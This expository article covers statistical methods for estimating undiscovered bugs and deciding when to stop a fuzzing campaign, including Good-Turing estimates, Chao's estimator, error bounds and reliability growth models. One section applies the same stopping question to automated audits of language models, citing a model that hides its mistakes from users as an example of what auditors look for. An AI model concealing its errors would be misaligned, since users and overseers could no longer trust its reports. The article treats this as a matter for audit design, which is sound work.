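# Estimating undiscovered bugs and deciding when to stop a fuzzing campaign

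## What fuzzing samples and what a stopping rule needs to know

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating inputs, running a program on each one and watching for failures. The tool that does this is a fuzzer, and one continuous run of it against one program is a campaign. Many of the inputs are malformed, such as a picture file with an impossible width or a web address full of stray symbols. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. It lists Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Cisco among the companies that fuzz their own products to find flaws before attackers do.

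A fuzzer needs an automatic sign that a run went wrong. The crudest is a crash, when the program stops abruptly after an illegal step such as writing to memory outside its own. Manès and colleagues call the program that decides whether a run broke the rules a bug oracle, and some oracles detect errors that would not cause a crash. AddressSanitizer, for example, is a tool that testers build into a program to stop the run at once when it detects a memory error, even one that might otherwise have had no visible effect. A fuzzer with only this oracle might run an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's rights and record nothing. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, says that every statistical guarantee about fuzzing covers only the kinds of bug that the oracle can recognize.

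Besides failures, many fuzzers record code coverage, the portion of the program's code that the inputs so far have executed. They can measure it in statements, blocks (stretches of instructions that always execute together), branches (the two ways out of an "if") or paths (whole routes through the program). A blackbox fuzzer doesn't use coverage and, in the simplest case, draws all its inputs from one fixed distribution. *Refined Grey-Box Fuzzing with SIVO* (2021) describes how a greybox fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, adds any input that reaches new code, and makes later inputs from the pool. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes. A blackbox fuzzer that picks bytes at random gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, a greybox fuzzer can keep an input with the first byte right and build on it, so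 thousands of tries may be enough. But building on earlier inputs changes the fuzzer's sampling probabilities during the campaign, and statisticians call the resulting estimation error adaptive bias.

### Why a campaign without crashes leaves the question open

A fuzzing campaign has no natural last input. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, calculated how long exhaustive testing would take for a single component, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. This led to his much-repeated remark that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". He concluded that confidence in a program has to come from its structure, through reasoning about its text.

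A week of fuzzing without crashes is equally consistent with a program that has no bugs, one with a bug that one input in a trillion triggers, and one whose bugs all lie in code the fuzzer cannot reach. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that software testers have little reason to extrapolate from the cases they have tried to those they have not. Engineers can load a bridge at a few critical points and infer how it bears other loads, because small changes in load have small effects, but a program can take a completely different path when one character of its input changes.

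Böhme has two replies to this. The first is that statistical estimation requires random draws but does not require similar inputs to behave similarly, just as a pollster can use a random sample without assuming that neighbors vote alike. This is right for blackbox fuzzing but less certain for greybox fuzzing, where the draws do not come from one distribution. The second reply concerns an easily written counterexample, a program with a branch so improbable that no sample would provide evidence of it. Böhme argues that typical programs are not like this, a claim that only experiments can settle. If it holds, a campaign still cannot establish that a program has no bugs, but it can support the weaker claim that the probability of the next input from this fuzzer revealing a new bug is at most some small value.

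### Inputs as individuals, bugs as species

The statistics for estimating undiscovered bugs come largely from ecology. In one survey of a tropical forest, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 arthropods from less than half a hectare. They counted 6,144 species, but nobody can tell from that count alone how many they missed. *STADS* (software testing as discovery of species; Böhme, 2018) maps fuzzing onto this problem. Each input is a collected individual, and its species is the bug it triggers or the block or path it executes. A species is abundant if a large share of the generated inputs belongs to it, and rare if only a few do.

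His central hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species lies in the rare ones already found. If every known path has turned up hundreds of times, another path of similar frequency is unlikely to have been missed. But if half of the known paths have turned up exactly once (such species are called singletons), there are probably many more to find.

Alan Turing had this idea during the Second World War. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) explains that German naval operators using the Enigma cipher machine picked a three-letter group from a book, though not at random, and enciphered it with one of nine tables. British codebreakers could therefore test each table by checking whether it turned the day's traffic into popular groups, but there were 17,576 possible groups and far too few messages to estimate each one's popularity directly. Turing instead used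 the number of groups seen once, twice, three times and so on. His assistant I. J. Good published the method in 1953, with Turing's permission but without revealing its origin. Even *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) described this part of the work in terms of animals and words, and its use against the naval Enigma became public only in 2000.

For fuzzing, the most important part of the Good-Turing method is its estimate of the chance that the next draw is new, which is the number of singletons divided by the number of draws. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, tests this estimate on a simplified simulation of the Enigma problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared before.

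Fuzzing differs from sampling species in a forest in a few ways. The "forest" contains only the inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its starting files and its rules for altering them, so a conclusion about it does not carry over to a different fuzzer, still less to an attacker who writes inputs by hand. One input also executes many blocks, as if each trap caught dozens of species at once. Recording the blocks that every input reaches adds a lot of overhead, so researchers often pool all the inputs from a fixed period into one sampling unit, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) describes. If that period is fifteen minutes, an estimate for the "next test" refers to the next fifteen minutes of fuzzing.

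### Four questions that need different answers

People who ask whether a campaign has found enough bugs may want to know how many remain, how likely the next test is to reveal another, how likely a user is to encounter one, or what more effort would achieve. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that one defect on the sign-in screen endangers more people than ten in a settings menu that hardly anyone opens.

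Some invented numbers show how much the answers can differ. Suppose the fuzzer triggers each of the ten menu bugs once in 1,000 inputs, because it tries the menu as often as any other screen, while only one user in 100,000 ever encounters any given one. The sign-in bug affects users with an apostrophe in their surname, who are one in 50, but the fuzzer produces such a name only once in a million inputs. Also assume that no input or user triggers more than one bug, and that the developers fix every bug the fuzzer finds.

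| State of the program | Bugs left | Chance that the next test reveals one | Chance that a user meets one | Further tests for an even chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any testing | 11 | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 50 | 69 |
| After 10,000 inputs and the repairs | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | about 693,000 |
| After repair of the sign-in bug alone | 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 69 |

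The second row shows the campaign's likely result. Running 10,000 inputs will almost certainly reveal all ten menu bugs, but has only about a 1% chance of revealing the other bug. Fixing the ten menu bugs reduces the chance of a new find per test ten-thousandfold but makes users hardly any safer. In the third row, a user named O'Brien revealed the other bug by trying to sign in before the release. Fixing it makes users about 200 times safer, even though the ten menu bugs remain.

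The gap arises because a fuzzer doesn't generate inputs as often as they occur in real use, so its chance of hitting a given bug differs from a user's. Collecting more fuzzing data doesn't close the gap. One remedy is an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use, but it is hard to obtain. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose applying the Good-Turing estimate to reports from beta testers instead, so that each draw is a user. This works only if the reports record every encounter with a bug, because a bug tracker with one entry per defect would make every bug look like a singleton, seen only once.

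### From bugs to code

For the chance of a find on the next test, the literature works with three quantities. Residual risk, r, is the probability that the next test reveals a bug not seen before. Discovery probability, m, is the probability that it reveals at least one new species of any kind. Coverage rate, U, is the expected number of new species in the next test, where the species are code elements. After n tests,

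r(n) ≤ m(n) ≤ U(n).

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the definitions behind this chain. The left-hand inequality holds because a new bug is itself a new species, so every test that reveals one also counts toward m. The right-hand inequality holds because a test that reveals anything new reveals at least one new species, and may reveal hundreds. If each input belongs to exactly one species, as with paths, m and U are equal. With blocks, U can be much larger than m. Suppose that one input in 1,000 covers an unexplored part of the program containing 1,000 blocks, and that nothing else is left to find. Then m is 0.001 and U is 1. In a more extreme example from Lee and Böhme, the first run of a program passes through 23 blocks and the estimated coverage rate is 23, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

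The left-hand inequality holds only if bugs count as species alongside the code. A line that divides one number by another may run a million times without error and then fail the first time the divisor is zero, without reaching any new code. If "new species" meant only new code, r could exceed m. The Fuzzing Book splits each species into the inputs that follow a given path and expose a vulnerability and those that follow the same path and do not, which makes the inequality true by definition. Until the campaign finds a bug, however, the estimate of m is still based only on the code reached, so it does not reflect undiscovered bugs in code that has already run many times.

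Testers count paths instead of bugs because bugs are usually too rare. Böhme ran the greybox fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. It generated 973 million inputs and no crashes. With bugs as the species, there are no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero after a week, just as it would have been after the first minute. With paths as the species, AFL had found 4,944 after 12 hours, including 447 singletons, and the estimates implied that finding the next new path would take about 142,000 more inputs. After 24 hours, it had found roughly 150 more paths, the total number of singletons had fallen to 95, and the expected number of inputs needed to find another path had risen to 1.3 million.

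Those figures help a tester judge what further fuzzing would find, at least for paths. The fuzzer's ordinary display would have misled the tester by suggesting that the campaign was speeding up, because the last new path was 18 minutes old at 12 hours but 31 seconds old at 24 hours.

Code coverage also matters because, as *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) states, a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that it cannot reach. But the division by zero shows that reaching the code is not always enough to find the bug.

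A stopping rule sets a threshold on one of these quantities. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when a campaign yields fewer than 10 new branches per 15 minutes. Lee and Böhme suggest stopping when the estimated discovery probability falls to a value such as one in a million. Discovery probability is an upper bound on residual risk, so overestimating it wastes machine time but does not make the program look safer than it is. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully because, at 1,000 inputs per second, an event with a probability of one in a million per input happens about every 17 minutes. Anyone who ran the same fuzzer for another day would almost certainly find a bug with that probability.

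### The same question in an audit of a language model

An automated behavioral audit uses other models to search for unwanted behavior in a language model. An auditing agent receives a short seed instruction, such as "find out whether the model hides its mistakes from the user", and holds a conversation with the target model. A judge model then scores the conversation. In the species analogy, a conversation is an individual caught and a type of unwanted behavior is a species. The judge serves as the oracle and has the same limits as other oracles.

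Such a system can always run one more test, as a fuzzer can, and someone has to decide how much testing makes a clean result meaningful. Certifiers of medical devices already face this decision. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme recounts a meeting with a company whose fuzzer is part of a security certification for these devices. The scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was allowable, so the individual researcher decided, mostly from experience.

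An auditor who has read 1,000 conversations without a new finding can ask all four questions about the model. The answers can differ from each other here too, because an auditing agent told to provoke deception holds conversations that few users would ever start. When unwanted behavior is too rare to count, it is less obvious what the auditor should count instead, because a conversation with a language model has no list of code blocks for the auditor to check off.

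## Mathematical results on inferring the unseen from what was seen once or twice

Any estimate of what a campaign has missed depends on a model of how the draws arise. In the simplest model, each draw belongs to species i with a fixed probability pᵢ, and the draws are independent. Böhme points out that this model allows a fuzzer to favor some kinds of input, as long as its probabilities stay the same throughout the campaign. Blackbox fuzzing from one distribution meets this condition. The week-long campaign on libjpeg-turbo used AFL, a greybox fuzzer whose probabilities change as it runs, so it is a useful check on how much accuracy the formulas lose as a result.

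### The probability that the next draw is new

The chance that species i is still missing after n draws is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the next draw then reveals it with probability pᵢ. Adding this up over all species gives the expected discovery probability:

E[m(n)] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Now make one more draw and count the singletons. Species i is a singleton after n + 1 draws if one draw hit it and the other n missed. The hit can fall in any of n + 1 positions, so the expected number of singletons is

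E[f1(n + 1)] = (n + 1) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Dividing the expected number of singletons after n + 1 draws by n + 1 gives the same sum as before, which is the expected total probability of the unseen species after n draws. The tester doesn't need to know how many species there are or how common any of them is.

A tester who has made only n draws uses f1/n, which on average equals the discovery probability after n − 1 draws. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, explain this intuitively. A draw would have been new to someone who had seen only the other draws if it is the only one of its species, and the share of draws for which this is true is f1/n. Turing apparently had a simple demonstration of his own, but Good later forgot the details, according to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*.

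Because of the one-draw mismatch, f1/n is slightly too high on average. The excess is Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at most 1/n and usually close to 2·f2/n². After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had 447 singletons from 63.6 million inputs, which gives an estimated discovery probability of about 7 in a million. The mismatch adds less than 4 in 100 trillion to that estimate.

If one draw can contain several species, as when an input executes many blocks, the algebra is unchanged, but f1/n estimates the coverage rate U rather than the discovery probability. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) gives a confidence interval for this case that is valid at every sample size and for any set of probabilities.

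### How many species remain

Write f0 for the number of species that the campaign has not yet found. Its expected value, and that of the doubletons, have the same form as the sums above:

E[f0] = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

E[f2] = (n(n − 1)/2) Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻².

The tester can observe f1 and f2 but not f0. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality links the three. It states that (Σ aᵢbᵢ)² ≤ (Σ aᵢ²)(Σ bᵢ²) for any two lists of numbers. Take aᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)^(n/2) and bᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n/2 − 1). Then Σ aᵢbᵢ is E[f1]/n, Σ aᵢ² is E[f0], and Σ bᵢ² is 2·E[f2]/(n(n − 1)). Rearranging gives

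E[f0] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) · E[f1]²/(2·E[f2]).

Replacing the expected counts with the observed ones and taking (n − 1)/n as 1 gives the statistician Anne Chao's estimator of the total number of species, S(n) + f1²/(2·f2), where S(n) is the number found so far. When there are no doubletons, a variant uses f1(f1 − 1)/2 as the second term to avoid dividing by zero.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every species has the same probability. Common species add almost nothing to any of the sums, so in practice the two sides are nearly equal if the rare species are about equally rare. Otherwise, the estimate is too low. Suppose a campaign hits each of 1,000 species once on average, and each of another 1,000 species 0.01 times on average. It will typically miss about 1,358 species and have around 378 singletons and 184 doubletons, from which Chao's formula estimates 388 missing species.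 Nearly all the singletons come from the first group, so they carry hardly any information about the second.

The jackknife, a general method for removing bias, gives a different estimate. Leaving out one draw removes a species from the count only if that species was seen just once, so the average count from n − 1 draws is S(n) − f1/n. If the number of missing species shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the expected count after n draws is S − a/n for some constant a. Then n·S(n) − (n − 1)·S(n − 1) equals S on average, because the two terms in a cancel. Replacing S(n − 1) with the leave-one-out average gives the first jackknife estimate, which is S(n) + f1 for large n. The second jackknife allows for a further term in 1/n² and gives S(n) + 2·f1 − f2.

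The number of missing species need not shrink this way. It falls exponentially if they are all equally rare, and more slowly than 1/n if many are extremely rare.

In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, which allows a rough check of the estimates. The 24-hour count is approximate, so the estimates in that column are too.

| | At 12 hours | At 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
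| Singletons, doubletons | 447, 70 | 95, 42 |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| First jackknife | 5,391 | about 5,190 |
| Second jackknife | 5,768 | about 5,240 |
| Chao's estimate | 6,371 | about 5,200 |

The first-order jackknife estimate at 12 hours differs from the week's total by one path. This close match is luck, because the same formula at 24 hours, with twice the data, is about 200 paths too low. Chao's estimate at 12 hours is about 18% above the week's total, which is unexpected for an estimator meant to give a lower bound.

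The counts alone cannot give an upper bound on the number of species. Suppose libjpeg-turbo had another million paths, each with a probability of one in 10¹⁸ per input. The chance of AFL hitting any of them in 63.6 million inputs is about 0.006%, so the counts would almost certainly be the same with or without them. Together, these paths would add only one in a trillion per input to the discovery probability, which is practically nothing. A tester can therefore hope to limit the chance of another discovery, but not the number of bugs left.

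### What further testing would find

Suppose the f0 undiscovered species all have the same probability p. The ratio of expected singletons to expected undiscovered species is then np/(1 − p). Setting this equal to f1/f0 gives p = f1/(n·f0 + f1). A species with this probability escapes k more tests with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected number of finds in those tests is

f0 · [1 − (1 − f1/(n·f0 + f1))ᵏ].

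Böhme takes this formula from the ecologists' literature, along with their rule of thumb that k should not exceed n, so that the forecast reaches no further than twice the sample. The reason for the limit is easier to see without the assumption of equal probabilities. If fⱼ is the number of species seen j times, the expected number of finds in t·n further draws is, to a very close approximation,

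t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − t⁴·f4 + …

again with the observed counts standing in for expected ones. For t up to 1, no count has a weight above 1. At t = 3, the number of species seen ten times has a weight of 59,049, and the random error in that count swamps the answer. Other estimators can go further. Böhme cites a proof by Orlitsky and colleagues that reliable extrapolation is possible up to about log n times the original sample, which for 63.6 million draws is a factor of 18.

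For statement coverage, where the total number of statements is known, eight of Böhme's eleven forecasts on libjpeg-turbo came within one percentage point of the actual coverage. The worst forecast was made from the data at 10 minutes, when AFL had covered 70.5% of the statements. It put coverage at 15 minutes at 71.7%, but AFL reached 83.3%. He attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling.

For paths, the prediction was too high instead of too low. AFL generated another 61.2 million inputs between hours 12 and 24, which is just within the rule of thumb. With Chao's estimate of 1,427 undiscovered paths, the formula predicts that AFL would find about 371 new paths in that time, but AFL found about 150.

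### Why the 12-hour estimate was too high

Chance is not a plausible explanation. AFL found 448 more paths between hour 12 and the end of the week. Chao's formula would have given that number if the campaign had seen about 223 doubletons by hour 12. It had seen 70, and a count of 70 normally varies by chance by around 8 in either direction.

It is also unlikely that the missing thousand paths exist and a week was too short to reveal them. The first two terms of the series for further finds, t·f1 − t²·f2, never exceed the expected number of finds under any fixed distribution. For hours 12 to 24 they come to 365, more than twice what AFL found. The number of singletons also fell when it should have risen. If the probabilities had stayed fixed, the 12-hour counts would imply about 650 expected singletons at 24 hours, or more if some rare paths were much rarer than others, but there were 95.

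The counts rule out a fixed distribution, so the probabilities must have changed. When AFL keeps a new input, it makes altered copies of it, and some of these follow the same path as the original. A path that AFL had executed once at hour 12 could therefore become common soon afterwards. That would explain both the drop in singletons and the overestimate, because a singleton under AFL can be a path that the fuzzer found recently rather than one that is hard to find. The counts alone do not prove that this was the mechanism.

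Böhme expects adaptive bias to fade as a campaign goes on, because new finds become rarer and the probabilities settle. The 24-hour estimate fits this. It was about 4% below the number of paths AFL had found by the end of the week, as one would expect from a lower bound. Experiments on many campaigns are needed to test whether this holds for other programs.

### How far the estimate can be from the truth

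Even with a fixed distribution, an estimate that is right on average can be wrong in a particular campaign. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved limits on the error that require no assumption about the species' probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use them in a convenient form. With probability at least 1 − γ, the difference between f1/n and the discovery probability is at most

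1/n + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/n).

This margin is the sum of bounds on three errors. The 1/n is the largest possible one-draw mismatch. The true discovery probability also varies from sample to sample, by at most √(ln(4/γ)/n) with high probability. The estimate f1/n varies randomly too. Changing a single draw can move it by at most 2/n, so a standard inequality limits its variation to √2 times the previous bound. The 2.42 is 1 + √2, rounded up.

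At 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.16 for 1,000 draws and about 0.0006 for 63.6 million draws. The latter is still about 90 times the estimate of 0.000007. Reducing the margin to one in a million would require about 26 trillion inputs, or roughly 500 years of fuzzing at the speed of the libjpeg-turbo campaign.

The margin is so wide because it allows for the worst case, in which every draw could affect the number of singletons. In a campaign where 63.6 million inputs follow only 4,944 paths, almost no draw does. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, exploit this. Their interval also needs only independent draws, but its width depends mainly on the square root of the number of species found. For large n, their upper limit on the discovery probability is approximately

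[f1 + 4.83·√(S(n)·x) + 14.3·x + (4x/3)(x + ln n)]/n,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − 7e⁻ˣ. For 95% confidence x is 4.94, and the 12-hour counts give an upper limit of about 2.2 in 100,000. That is three times the estimate instead of 90 times. With 5,400 paths and no singletons left, a tester could certify a discovery probability below one in a million after just over a billion inputs, slightly more than AFL generated in its week.

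An approximate interval gives a narrower margin still. Chang and colleagues use √(f1 + 2·f2)/n as the standard error of f1/n, which puts the 12-hour discovery probability between 6.3 and 7.8 in a million. In their simulations, the guaranteed interval of Favaro and Naulet was much wider than necessary and contained the true value almost every time. But the approximate interval relies on a limit theorem whose known conditions fail for some distributions. It also fails when there are no singletons or doubletons, because it shrinks to the single value zero. For samples with very few of either, Chang and colleagues use a different interval, whose upper end is about 3.7/n when there are no singletons.

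Tighter bounds therefore help a great deal when the draws are independent, but they don't correct adaptive bias. Between hours 12 and 24, AFL averaged about 2.5 new paths per million inputs, down from 7 per million. That is a larger fall than one would expect from any fixed distribution with those counts.

#### Limits that no estimator can overcome

All these margins are absolute, but a tester might prefer a relative one, such as an estimate within 20% of the true value. Favaro and Naulet proved that no method can guarantee this for every distribution at a given sample size. For example, a program might have two paths, with only a tiny share δ of inputs taking the second. If all n inputs tested so far took the first path, the tester has the same data whether δ is 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁵, and no single estimate is within 20% of both.

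In that example more data would eventually help, because the rare path would be found. Mossel and Ohannessian proved the stronger result that for some distributions the relative error does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. They start from a distribution in which each species is half as probable as the one before. Further down the list, they split each species into two parts, one with a quarter of its probability and the other with three quarters, but leave open which part is larger. Suppose a sample contains the first part of such a pair but not the second, and nothing rarer. The discovery probability is then 7/5 as high if the missing part is the larger one as it is if the missing part is the smaller one. The sample can be identical in both cases, so every estimator is substantially wrong in at least one of them. This situation recurs at ever larger sample sizes.

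The probability of such a confusing sample in their proof is only about 2 in 10,000, though they did not seriously try to find the largest value that works. The result also doesn't apply when the probabilities of rare species fall off slowly, as in a power law. In that case, f1/n does converge in relative terms. Whether a given program's paths follow such a pattern has to be determined from data.

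Despite the impossibility results, an absolute upper limit on the discovery probability is enough for a stopping rule that requires this probability to be below some threshold. The results do mean that, without further assumptions, nobody can say how far below the limit the true value lies.

Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) proved another negative result in *Besting Good–Turing*, that Good–Turing methods are not the best way to estimate a whole distribution, meaning the probability of each individual species. This has little bearing on when to stop a campaign, because it doesn't concern f1/n as an estimate of the total probability of the unseen.

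### Runs that find nothing

AFL found no crashes in libjpeg-turbo, so the tester can also directly bound the probability of a crash. If each input has probability p of causing one, n inputs all pass without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. After n clean tests, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 973 million inputs of the full week, the limit is 3.1 in a billion, which would produce three crashes a week on average.

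At 12 hours, the rule of three bounds the crash probability at 4.7 in 100 million, about 150 times lower than the 7 in a million from f1/n. If all inputs came from one distribution and no test had failed, there would be no reason to count paths to bound the residual risk. Counting paths is useful because real campaigns differ from this ideal. The rule of three depends only on the number of inputs, so for the same number of inputs it gives the same bound for a fuzzer that has been stuck for days as for one that is still reaching new code. With a greybox fuzzer, a newly found path can make a previously near-impossible crash fairly likely an hour later. A large number of singletons is a sign that this may still happen.

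According to Böhme, the software-testing researchers Hamlet and Taylor objected, more basically, that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, the tester cannot claim with any degree of confidence that none exists. This is correct, and the rule of three doesn't contradict it, because a clean run is compatible with every positive probability below 3/n.

A limit of 3/n may also be useless if the requirement is strict enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight-control software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel, and one failure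 would be too few for a reliable estimate.

They then asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the failures that occur while developers repair the program. In their data, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line through the logarithms of these probabilities, when extended, reached the required level only after developers had removed 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

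This argument depends heavily on the speed of testing. At ten inputs per second, the flight-control requirement corresponds to a failure probability of 2.8 in 10¹⁵ per input, so by the rule of three about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ clean tests are needed. According to Böhme in 2018, OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, ran about 10 trillion inputs a day across all its projects. At that rate the tests would take about 108 days. Butler and Finelli considered faster testing but thought it unrealistic for real-time systems, which typically use all the computing power available. Even where the speed is achievable, the inputs would have to arrive in the same proportions as in flight and the oracle would have to recognize every wrong output, and an ordinary fuzzing campaign meets neither condition.

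Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also in 1993, came to a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. If the tester at first considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after n clean tests the chance that the next k tests are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which is about one half when k equals n. A clean week gives this tester roughly even odds of another clean week. Someone who starts more optimistic gets better odds, but the extra confidence comes from the initial belief and not from the tests. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability one can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

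### From the fuzzer's inputs to the program's users

All of these results concern the distribution that the draws come from. For Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, the draws are beta testers' encounters with bugs, and they derive f1/n in a new way. Their model gives each bug met at least twice its own probability. It attributes the singletons, the bugs met only once, to a reservoir of infinitely many bugs, each so rare that nobody would meet the same one twice. If the f1 singletons have total probability Q, they contribute a factor of at most (Q/f1)^f1 to the likelihood when treated as separate ordinary bugs, but Q^f1 when all are drawn from the reservoir. The reservoir therefore explains the data better, and the likelihood is greatest when the reservoir holds f1/n of the total probability.

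Some singletons will be ordinary bugs that happened to turn up once, so f1/n overstates the users' risk on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore describe it as a conservative upper bound. They checked it on a simulated program with 20 bugs, all equally likely to be encountered.

| Encounters | Average f1/n | Average true risk | Samples in which f1/n was at least the true risk |
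|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100% |
| 400 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100% |

The averages are in the right order in every row, allowing for rounding. But a developer has only one sample, and with 25 encounters the supposed upper bound was too low almost half the time. A limit that holds in 95% of samples must be much higher. In a typical sample of 25, with 7 singletons and 5 doubletons, f1/n is 0.28, while the upper end of the approximate interval from Chang and colleagues is about 0.60.

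The 89% at 100 encounters is less reassuring than it looks, because in about 89% of those samples the testers had met all 20 bugs. The true risk was then zero, so any estimate would have passed. In the other samples at least one bug was missing, so the risk was at least 5%. For f1/n to reach 5%, a sample would need five singletons, and the average was below one. The bound therefore failed in nearly every sample with a missing bug.

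Fixing a bug can expose others that it hid. If a program crashes at the sign-in screen, for example, nobody can reach the bugs on the screens behind it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that hidden bugs need no separate treatment, because only users who would have encountered the first bug can reach them, so their combined probability cannot exceed that of the first. This argument holds if testers have not found the first bug. But if many testers reported the crash, it is not a singleton and adds nothing to f1/n. Once developers fix it, all those users can go on to the screens behind it, which no tester has seen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas do say that each estimate applies only to the version of the program that produced the reports, so developers need new reports to get an estimate for the repaired version.

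## Reliability growth models and the failure records they are fitted to

Long before fuzzers existed, engineers had to decide when to stop testing. In ordinary testing, developers fix the bug that caused each failure and testing continues, so failures usually become rarer. A reliability growth model is a curve fitted to the times of past failures. Testers extend the curve to forecast how many more failures will occur and how soon.

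According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the record behind such a curve contains either the times between failures or the number of failures in each period, and the models use no information about the program's internal structure. Time is best measured as the program's running time because, as Musa and Ackerman point out in *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989), software can fail only when it is running.

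Growth curves are close relatives of the formulas for undiscovered species. Suppose that bug i causes failures at an average rate of λᵢ per day of testing (its size, for short) and that developers remove it at its first failure. After t days it is still there with probability e^(−λᵢt), so the program's expected failure rate is

λ(t) = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢt).

This is the expected discovery probability, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, with days in place of draws. Removing a bug at its first failure leaves the same record as keeping it and ignoring its later failures, which is how Musa and Ackerman count when a repair comes late. The growth models also assume a pattern in the bug sizes, pᵢ, which lets them forecast months ahead if that assumption is right. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't need the assumption, but it covers only the next draw.

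### Three assumptions about the size of bugs

Jelinski and Moranda (1972) assumed that a program starts with N bugs, each of which adds φ to the failure rate. Before the ith failure, N − i + 1 bugs remain, so the failure rate is (N − i + 1)φ, and each repair lowers it by φ. In this model, testing eventually produces exactly N failures.

Testers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the N and φ that make the observed record most probable. If n is the number of failures and tᵢ is the wait before failure i, the best φ for a given N is n/Σ(N − i + 1)tᵢ. The denominator is the number of "bug-days" of testing, so ten bugs present for three days count as 30. A computer then compares the possible values of N.

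Goel and Okumoto (1979) described the expected number of failures by time t as

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

All bugs again have the same size, b, but the number of bugs is now random, with average a. Jelinski and Moranda treated that number as fixed, and *The Use of Cuckoo Search in Estimating the Parameters* (2013) calls this difference fundamental. The failure rate at time t is abe^(−bt), which is b times the expected number of bugs left. The expected total number of failures is finite.

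For a test of length T with n failures, maximum likelihood gives two equations. The first, a(1 − e^(−bT)) = n, makes the curve pass through the final count. The second sets the average failure time equal to 1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1), which is below T/2 for every positive b. If the average failure time lies in the second half of the test, there is no solution, because the failures are not becoming rarer. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) recommends fitting several models and warns that none may give reasonable results if the record shows no growth.

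Musa and Okumoto (1984) dropped the assumption of equal sizes. Their curve is

m(t) = (1/θ)·ln(λ0θt + 1),

where λ0 is the failure rate at the start. The rate at time t is λ0/(λ0θt + 1), which equals λ0e^(−θm(t)). With θ = 0.04, each failure and repair therefore lowers the rate by about 4% of its current value. Early repairs remove large bugs and later ones remove small bugs. Testers estimate λ0 and θ by maximum likelihood as well. Musa and Ackerman consider this model particularly suitable when some kinds of input are much more common than others.

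A logarithm grows without limit, so the model implies an infinite number of failures, at ever longer intervals. The sum for λ(t) matches the Musa-Okumoto rate if bugs have no smallest size and, below some largest size, every tenfold range of sizes contains the same number of bugs, 2.3/θ. With θ = 0.0425, that number is 54, so 54 bugs each cause a failure once every 100 to 1,000 days, another 54 once every 1,000 to 10,000 days, and so on without end.

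### How far the forecasts can differ

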